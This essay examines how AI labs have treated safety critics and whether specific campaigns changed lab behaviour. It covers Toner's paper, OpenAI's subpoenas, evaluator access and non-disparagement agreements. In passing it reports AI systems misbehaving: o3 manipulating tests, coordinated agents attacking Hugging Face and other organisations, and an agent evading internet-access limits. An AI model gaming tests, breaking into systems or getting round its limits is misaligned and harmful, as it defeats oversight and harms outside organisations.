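Safety staff seldom decide how a lab treats a critic. Executives choose the outside testers, lawyers send the subpoenas, and lobbyists fight over bills. A lab's leaders can therefore act against a critic while its safety researchers still read that critic's work. Scott Alexander forecast that the labs might stop supporting a safety community that declared war on them. When checking this forecast against real cases, it helps to know who at the lab acted and whether the critic had any cooperation to lose.

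Nearly all the public cases concern OpenAI. They reveal little about Google DeepMind, and Anthropic comes into only the latest ones.

### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, Helen Toner was an OpenAI board member and a strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That month, she and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how AI companies can show that they are serious about safety. They looked for costly signals, because a company that gives something up to keep its word is easier to believe than one that only makes promises. They wrote that Anthropic had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

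The criticism was mild, but Altman thought it harmful. The *New York Times* obtained an email on the subject, and according to Futurism's summary of the newspaper's story, Altman reprimanded Toner and said her paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* recounts the *Times*'s report that he also tried to remove her from the board. The *New Yorker* reported that he did this by playing the directors against each other, a claim that The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* traces to one unnamed source. Toner and other directors fired Altman in November, and she left when he came back.

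This is the clearest public case of a lab's leader trying to end a formal tie with someone over something she had published. But Toner was an unusual critic because she was a director. Companies generally expect directors to raise complaints in the boardroom, and a regulator could have quoted her paper against the company she helped to oversee. The accounts also come largely from unnamed people describing a power struggle, and two members of the new board later rejected Toner's version of events.

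The hostility toward Toner came from Altman, the chief executive, and none of these accounts describes OpenAI's researchers shunning her. Robison (2023) reports that when she left, Toner wrote that she had "enormous respect for the OpenAI team" and expected their paths to cross many times. She didn't mention Altman. Her seat on the board seems to have mattered more than her tone, which counts against the view that moderate wording protects a critic.

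### The subpoenas of 2025

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal order to hand over documents. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company, and worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

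OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and about the group's contacts with him and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin answered that no such documents existed. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

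Encode was not the only critic to be subpoenaed. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI. They were not all AI safety groups. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity, had objected to OpenAI's plans out of concern for assets the company had built up for charitable purposes. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. He wrote that if the company had simply asked whether Musk paid him, he would have said no.

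Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company issued the subpoenas because several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and it wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. He said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and might be working with OpenAI's competitors. He also called subpoenas a normal part of any lawsuit and said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, only sent comments on "harmonization with other standards", The Decoder reports.

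Encode's brief did give OpenAI's lawyers a reason to ask about Musk. It is harder to see why they needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill, unless they suspected a competitor was behind the bill too. Kwon's account of the lobbying was generous to OpenAI. The company had asked California's governor to treat a lab as complying with state rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice, which Calvin thought could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. Encode refused to hand over any documents and told Goldman it had heard nothing since, which suggests the documents weren't vital to the lawsuit.

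The subpoenas had some effect whatever OpenAI intended. Johnston said that insurers, citing the news coverage, had refused to cover his group. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff (2025) contacted that October for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their organisations. Such fear can silence people as effectively as actual punishment, though it doesn't prove that a lab would have punished them.

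None of this tests Alexander's forecast directly, because a small advocacy group or a local charity usually has no lab support to lose. OpenAI instead imposed a new burden on its critics, which he hadn't predicted.

### How OpenAI's own staff reacted

OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas on the day Calvin described them. He wrote that he might be risking his whole career by saying so, but that "this doesn't seem great", Goldman reports. He agreed with his employer that Musk was out to get the company. But he thought OpenAI could fight Musk using information that was already public and deal more constructively with bills like SB 53, and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

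An AI safety leader, whom Zeff doesn't name, described a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its research organisation. The researchers often published reports on the dangers of AI systems, while the government affairs team lobbied against SB 53. Calvin, who is outside the company, made a similar distinction. He accused OpenAI of intimidation, but said in the same thread that it published safety research "worthy of genuine praise" and that many of its employees cared about doing good. In this case, the critic and at least one senior employee more or less agreed after he made a harsh charge against the company's leaders.

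Achiam spoke alone, but more than 1,200 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the employees' open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some signatories from OpenAI used stronger language than the letter. Leo Gao, for example, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

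The letter is weak evidence that lab employees can now criticise their employers safely. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism the month before. The signatories said competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone, which puts more blame on the race than on any one company. An employee who signs a letter that the chief executive supports takes much less risk than Achiam did.

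A more worrying dispute arose that October, when OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to him or to outsiders.

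Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator too much may also be breaking a company rule. Neither man said he was fired for publicly criticizing OpenAI. But if their explanation is right, OpenAI damaged the ordinary contact between its staff and outside researchers, which a subpoena to an advocacy group doesn't affect.

### An evaluator with something to lose

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, depends heavily on the labs for access. It is a better test of Alexander's forecast than Encode because OpenAI could have stopped working with METR at any time.

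In 2025 METR complained publicly about having too little time to test OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini. It also reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI denied compromising on safety but kept working with METR. In late July 2026 OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, into its offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

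Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first offered them two days on site. After they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two more days. After they reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Over six days they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

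OpenAI controlled much of the investigation's scope and what could be published. It chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the report that they couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the report except a general description of the agreement's terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version.

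Some readers objected to calling such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. The investigators partly agreed, writing in a footnote that METR needs good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage labs from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

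The footnote is some of the best evidence that dependence on access affects what critics publish. The investigators adjusted their judgements because they were thinking about the next investigation, without OpenAI having to threaten anyone. Readers can't tell how large the adjustment was.

They still published embarrassing findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. That week, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. According to The Decoder, METR also said that proper investigations would need much more access than it had been given, including permission to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Within three months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let METR do more.

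### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that labs should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

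After the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught the underlying problems, which arose much earlier. It called existing access insufficient. OpenAI picked Apollo as an assessor seven weeks later, so the criticism evidently didn't rule it out. But Apollo was criticising a practice common to the whole industry, and it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself.

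Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms at Anthropic, which differ a good deal from Apollo's at OpenAI.

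| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the staff in advance, and must join in before other staff say anything substantive |
| What the lab withholds | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anything it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
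| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that the redactions go too far | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

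The other three agreements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI said in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine is quoting OpenAI's own words here. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an inspector.

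Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that she told NPR an employee who had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly be an employee. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

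In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but said that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as keeping a weaker commitment, the White House accord on AI safety that it signed in late September. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to the access Altman had promised.

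His judgement seems right. Anthropic has so far kept its promise with METR, at least on paper, while OpenAI has kept only part of Altman's promise. The weak point in Anthropic's programme is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic named as an evaluator and will pay directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties. METR's arrangement will face a harder test when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

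### What the record of access leaves out

METR and Apollo each complained about their access and then got more, but this doesn't show that labs reward honest critics, because the labs had other strong reasons to give evaluators more access. Agents from both labs had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both labs had signed the White House accord, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four assessors. OpenAI might have invited METR in for these reasons even if it resented what METR had published.

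Refusals are also hard to detect, because a lab doesn't have to announce that it decided against working with a critic, and the critic may never learn that the lab considered it. Suppose ten groups work with a lab and three of them criticise it harshly. If the lab quietly lets those three agreements lapse, and the groups say nothing because they hope to return, the public will see seven groups still working with the lab and no sign that anyone lost access because of criticism. Labs could help by publishing how many requests for access they turn down and why.

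The critics who keep their access may also be the ones a lab finds easiest to tolerate. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire test or study AI systems, and none of them is a campaign group. METR's footnote shows how someone who wants to be invited back might soften a report. The way labs treat these groups is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an evaluator that told people to quit OpenAI or called for it to shut down. So far the evidence fits the middle view better than Alexander's fear of a general rupture, but the case he would have feared most hasn't been tested.

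### Paul Christiano and the break with Constellation

People in the safety community can also end cooperation themselves, sometimes with each other. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His more important post is on the Foundation's safety and security committee, which has formal power to halt a model's release.

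Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside. He also acknowledged that being a director had softened his writing.

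The appointment shows that OpenAI will give a formal role to someone who thinks its industry could cause a catastrophe. It is less clear whether OpenAI would do the same for a public critic. Christiano kept his disagreements largely private when he worked there, which was one of Richard Ngo's complaints about him.

Ngo responded by resigning his membership of Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. He said he was "sad and disappointed", and that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to "behave in low-integrity ways". He saw the new role as a commitment not to discuss the AI companies honestly. Constellation hadn't made the appointment, but Ngo thought Christiano's outlook had influenced its strategy more than anyone else's, and he no longer wanted to belong to a group that followed it. Another forum member doubted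 that Christiano still had so much influence, since he had written little in public after joining the government.

So the break was between safety researchers, and no lab had to do anything to cause it. Alexander had paid less attention to the chance that a lab's friendly gesture towards one member of the community would drive another away.

Others defended Christiano's choice as a division of labour. One forum member suggested that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and try to influence them from inside, even if they have to stop speaking out publicly, while others stay independent and say what they think. Another asked why anyone should accept having to choose. Both have a point. The arrangement could work if the independents can still find out what the insiders know, but a director who has promised confidentiality can't tell them much. If independents leave the places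 where the two groups meet, they will learn even less.

One reader considered technical work at OpenAI unethical but thought the board seat defensible, because he or she trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if OpenAI wouldn't listen. Someone then asked Christiano about the non-disparagement agreement he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned publicly. Christiano answered at length, and the reader found his explanation reasonable.

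Most of the time, outsiders have to rely on this kind of trust instead of evidence. They will see which models OpenAI releases, but if Christiano argues against a release and loses, they will know only if he or someone else who was there tells them.

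## Have campaigns with specific demands changed what labs do?

Criticism can be worth some lost cooperation if it makes a lab behave better. Campaigns that asked for something specific, such as the removal of a contract clause or the publication of a safety report, are the easiest to judge because anyone can check whether the lab did it. It is harder to show that the lab did it because of the criticism.

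### How to tell whether a campaign worked

A campaign deserves credit for a change if the lab made it soon after critics publicly demanded it, the lab gave the criticism as its reason, and no lawsuit, regulator, rival or accident explains the change better.

The sooner a lab drops a policy after criticism, the less likely the timing is to be a coincidence. Suppose a lab was going to drop a policy anyway on some day in the coming year, with each day equally likely. The chance that it would do so within six days of a critical article is 6 in 365, or less than 2 percent. If the lab had planned to drop the policy at some point in the next two months, the chance is about 10 percent. So if a lab's claim that it was already fixing the problem is true, coincidence is more likely.

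The company's stated reason is the least reliable part of the test. Admitting that it gave in to pressure would invite more, so a lab's executives may say they had already planned the change. They may also credit critics for a decision they made for other reasons, in order to look responsive. The test is also strict, so a campaign can fail it and still have helped, for example by giving a regulator the arguments it needed.

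### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had earned, likely worth millions of dollars (Euronews, 2024). The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. According to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), everyone who left had signed until Daniel Kokotajlo refused, so outsiders did not know about it.

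Altman answered the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that this was "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI". He said the company was already fixing the paperwork and that former employees could contact him if they were worried. Critics wanted OpenAI to release everyone who had signed, even if they didn't ask.

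The following Wednesday, Vox published company documents. Business Insider reports that one of them, from April 2023, had Altman's signature, and Mowshowitz says the incorporation papers Altman signed gave the company the power to take equity back. On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said, according to NBC Los Angeles.

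This is close to a clear success. The agreements were secret until 17 May, so nobody could have demanded the change earlier. Critics demanded it over the next six days, and OpenAI largely complied. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating the documents in April. Mowshowitz doesn't believe this, because Vox had obtained an exit agreement dated 29 April that contained the old terms and was signed by the company's chief operating officer. Even if some lawyers had started on a fix, the publicity probably sped it up and extended it to people who had already left.

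No regulator had forced OpenAI to change the agreements by then. Whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 July asking it to act on them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI did have other troubles that May, when the leaders of its superalignment team had just resigned and Scarlett Johansson had accused it of copying her voice for ChatGPT. These gave it good reason to end at least one scandal quickly, but they don't explain why it rewrote these particular contracts.

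OpenAI's own employees may have had more influence than outside critics. They had been raising concerns since the first article, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and the threat affected the savings of almost anyone who held equity. A complaint about safety research in the same weeks achieved much less. Jan Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI neither explained why Leike's team hadn't received its promised computing power nor offered to make up for it.

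Critics then had trouble finding out what they had won. Bloomberg said the release covered a majority of former employees, but not all. Mowshowitz doubted that the message was legally binding, and pointed out that OpenAI still decided who could take part in its share sales, so it could punish a critic without cancelling any equity. One former employee, quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, got the release but feared that mentioning it would break the separate promise to keep the agreement secret, and had to email the company for permission. In August, US senator Grassley (2024) was still asking OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictions, and wanted to see the new documents.

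### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to promise not to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. He relied on private information he couldn't share. He knew of no threat to anyone's equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same thread. He said the company had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed could now say so, he wrote, and Anthropic wouldn't enforce the promise against people raising safety concerns. He asked readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers".

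His account caused a second argument. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there, had signed one and published its wording in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. It required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Anthropic then said it had only meant that everyone was now free to discuss such agreements, and had never meant to deny that they existed.

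Habryka was right about the wording. Whether McCandlish lied depends on what he knew, and Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about that clause.

Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's. Nanda received cash for signing and had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. A start-up founder said that an investor and a law firm had each supplied a severance template with both clauses. Anthropic never offered such an agreement to another researcher, who left in June 2023.

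If McCandlish's date is right, Habryka's post can't have caused the new policy, because Anthropic had already started on it. But 1 June was only nine days after OpenAI released its former staff from their agreements. Anthropic's leaders probably saw the outcry over OpenAI and looked at their own contracts. If so, the campaign against OpenAI changed Anthropic's policy before anyone had accused Anthropic. But McCandlish didn't say this, and one commenter asked why Anthropic had told nobody about its agreements until Habryka exposed them.

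There is stronger evidence that Habryka's post produced two smaller results. It led Anthropic to tell everyone who had signed that they could say so. It also helped Nanda, who, after the discussion began, asked to be released and was soon free of both the secrecy and the promise not to criticise. Mikhail Samin later reported that at least one earlier attempt to resist the terms had failed. If so, Anthropic refused a private request before the publicity and granted one after it, which is good evidence that the publicity helped. The two people's circumstances may have differed, however.

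Critics in the same thread made other requests of Anthropic, with less success. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, asked it to publish the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. He also asked it to say whether it had dropped its reported policy of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In November 2025, Samin was still asking for a clear answer about that policy.

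A more modest request went better. Employees could anonymously report violations of Anthropic's safety framework, but the reports went to McCandlish or, if they didn't trust him, to Daniela Amodei. Commenters pointed out that this was awkward for anyone whose complaint was about her brother, the chief executive. An Anthropic employee agreed and said they would suggest adding another director. A lab can easily change a contract template or a reporting line, whereas a promise about how powerful its models will be could lose it customers and investors.

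### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that made charitable grants. Opponents publicly called for months for the nonprofit to keep control.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees. In May OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts, and called for reforms to the company's leadership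 and oversight (Nolan, 2025).

The attorneys general's legal power explains the result better than the campaign does. OpenAI had legally pledged itself to a charitable purpose, so it needed the two attorneys general to accept its plan, and they could fight it in court. They obtained about 20 commitments before agreeing to a revised plan in October 2025. Under the deal, the nonprofit's mission takes priority over profit on safety and security questions, and the safety committee's power to stop a model's release is confirmed. OpenAI must also meet the attorneys general regularly and give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

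Critics may still have helped the officials decide to act. A lawyer who campaigned against the original plan believes public advocacy gave the officials "wind at their back" against a very rich opponent. He has an interest in thinking so, but elected officials do take more risks when voters are watching. "The OpenAI Files" appeared a month after OpenAI's main concession, so it could only have affected the later terms. Musk's lawsuit also added pressure, and he had far more money to spend than the nonprofits did.

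How much the opponents won depends on the comparison. The nonprofit has more power and a larger stake than it would have had under the December plan. But it lost its exclusive claim on AGI, which OpenAI can now sell like any other product, as can Microsoft until 2032. The safety committee would have to be willing to block a product worth billions, and when the deal was made it had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff.

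The campaign was also harder on its participants than the others were. OpenAI sent its subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring plan, while nobody is known to have suffered for complaining about the non-disparagement agreements after they became public. OpenAI had a stronger reason to fight this campaign because the restructuring was worth many billions of dollars.

Governments can get results that critics alone can't. In 2026 the US Commerce Department banned foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off temporarily. The government lifted the ban after weeks of talks in which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Under government pressure, OpenAI also delayed the wide release of a model and changed the model in ways that Altman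 didn't specify.

Outside audits were another demand that critics had long made and a government later adopted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House body gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### Google's late safety report

In May 2024 Google and other AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to be open about how they tested their models for severe risks. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It called the release experimental and said a report would follow when the model became generally available.

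Journalists and policy researchers complained in early April. Google published a short report on 16 April, two months before the model became generally available, and critics called it thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise and asked for clearer rules about when it would publish such reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

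Google published the report earlier than it had said it would, and the April complaints may be part of the reason. But Google never cited criticism, and it may have moved its schedule forward as more people began using the model. The parliamentarians' letter came four months after the report, so it could have influenced only later releases. If a lab publishes its next report on time, it may be responding to critics, to new laws or to what its rivals do.

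### Promises dropped and training paused

Samin publicly criticised Anthropic for removing its promise to plan for a pause in development. Three months later, in February 2026, the company went further and rewrote its safety framework, dropping its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause when it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. At least one of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its decision.

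Competition is the obvious explanation. A lab that pauses alone may lose its lead, so its leaders have a strong motive to remove the promise before they have to keep it. Dario Amodei has since asked governments to bind every lab, which is a different remedy from the one the institute wanted. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December Amodei set out what he thought an AI law should contain and described some steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

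Critics may even have contributed to the retreat by giving labs a reason to make vaguer promises. The February rewrite fits this explanation, but competition explains it at least as well, and is the reason the labs gave.

Accidents prompted labs to pause some training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said that month that it had stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused further training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. By December OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

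By most parts of the test, these pauses were not victories for critics. The demand for a pause had been public since the open letter of 2023, but the labs waited more than three years, then acted within weeks of an accident and gave the accident as their reason. They also paused particular kinds of work for a limited time, which is far less than the letter asked for.

Earlier campaigns might have affected how the labs reacted. An executive who has spent three years hearing about pauses may think of one sooner when something goes wrong, and may expect less ridicule for ordering it. No evidence from the labs supports this, but they would have little reason to mention it. Records of the meetings where executives chose to pause would help test this, particularly if they showed who proposed pausing and with what arguments.

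### What ratings have achieved

The safety grades that the Future of Life Institute gives AI companies have risen since it began publishing them in 2024. In the first edition Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore rose from a D+ at best to a C in under two years.

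Labs may have improved less than this suggests. Reviewers grade each area against fixed standards but decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab improved or the reviewers became more generous. The grades also don't track every promise critics care about. Labs were weakening their pledges to pause while their overall grades stayed well above their 2024 level.

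Some of the companies' grades have barely moved. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 companies got Ds and Fs for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling an AI more capable than people. Seven months later, no company did better than a C-, and most still got a D or worse.

Meta is the best candidate for a lab that improved in response to the index. Its ranking rose between those two editions, and the institute praised its more detailed safety framework and its rewards for people who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. A low grade might have encouraged these changes, but Meta didn't credit the index. The institute also says that Meta and four other labs published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and those deadlines explain Meta's framework at least as well as a low grade does.

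Meta also kept a non-disparagement practice that OpenAI and Anthropic had given up. Two years after those labs changed their agreements, the institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing one, so the outcry of 2024 evidently didn't change the whole industry.

Ratings have also had the modest effect of getting information out of companies. The institute sends them a questionnaire about matters they don't fully disclose, such as whistleblower protections, and five of the eight companies it graded in December 2025 answered. A company that answers hasn't necessarily changed anything, but outsiders learn something they can use in a later complaint.

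A lab that dislikes its grade can question the reviewers' impartiality. OpenAI has grounds to do so, because the seven reviewers in July 2026 included Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed less than a year earlier. But the panel ranked OpenAI second overall and first for assessing risks, because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The ranking gives little evidence that the panel was biased against the company.

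AI Lab Watch's grades helped 80,000 Hours advise people about jobs, but no lab is known to have changed a practice to improve its score. Stein-Perlman's requests to Anthropic were more precise than a score, since each was for a specific thing the company could publish or do.

Scores can also fall while companies are still being rated. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI developers reveal about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added criteria and companies by then, so some of the fall may come from those changes. The same caution applies to the earlier rise in the safety grades.

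### Why the best-known cases mislead

Successful campaigns are easier to remember. Suppose critics make 50 specific demands and labs grant five. If journalists cover all five successes but only five of the 45 refusals, someone who follows the news would know of ten demands and think half had been met, when the true figure is 10 percent. Some successes also stay hidden, because a lab may privately drop a plan to avoid bad headlines, and outsiders can't count these.

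A list of demands written in advance would give a fairer count. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index contains 30 recommendations to nine companies, and several are easy to check. For instance, it recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding an internal safety group, and that it assess a model's risks before staff use it widely instead of afterwards. A year later, someone could record which of the 30 the companies had adopted and compare them with changes nobody had requested.

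Until someone does this, the known cases support only a rough comparison.

| Demand | Time to response | Change | Company's stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should free former staff to criticise it | Six days in May 2024 | It released most of them and promised not to cancel their equity | The terms didn't reflect its values, and it was already changing them | A fix already under way, and anger among staff |
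| Anthropic should end secret non-disparagement agreements | It says it began before the complaint, nine days after OpenAI's release | It began removing the terms and let people disclose them | The terms conflicted with its mission | The outcry over OpenAI |
| OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control | About five months to the main concession, ten to the final deal | The nonprofit kept control but lost its exclusive claim on AGI | Talks with civic leaders and attorneys general | The attorneys general's legal power, and Musk's lawsuit |
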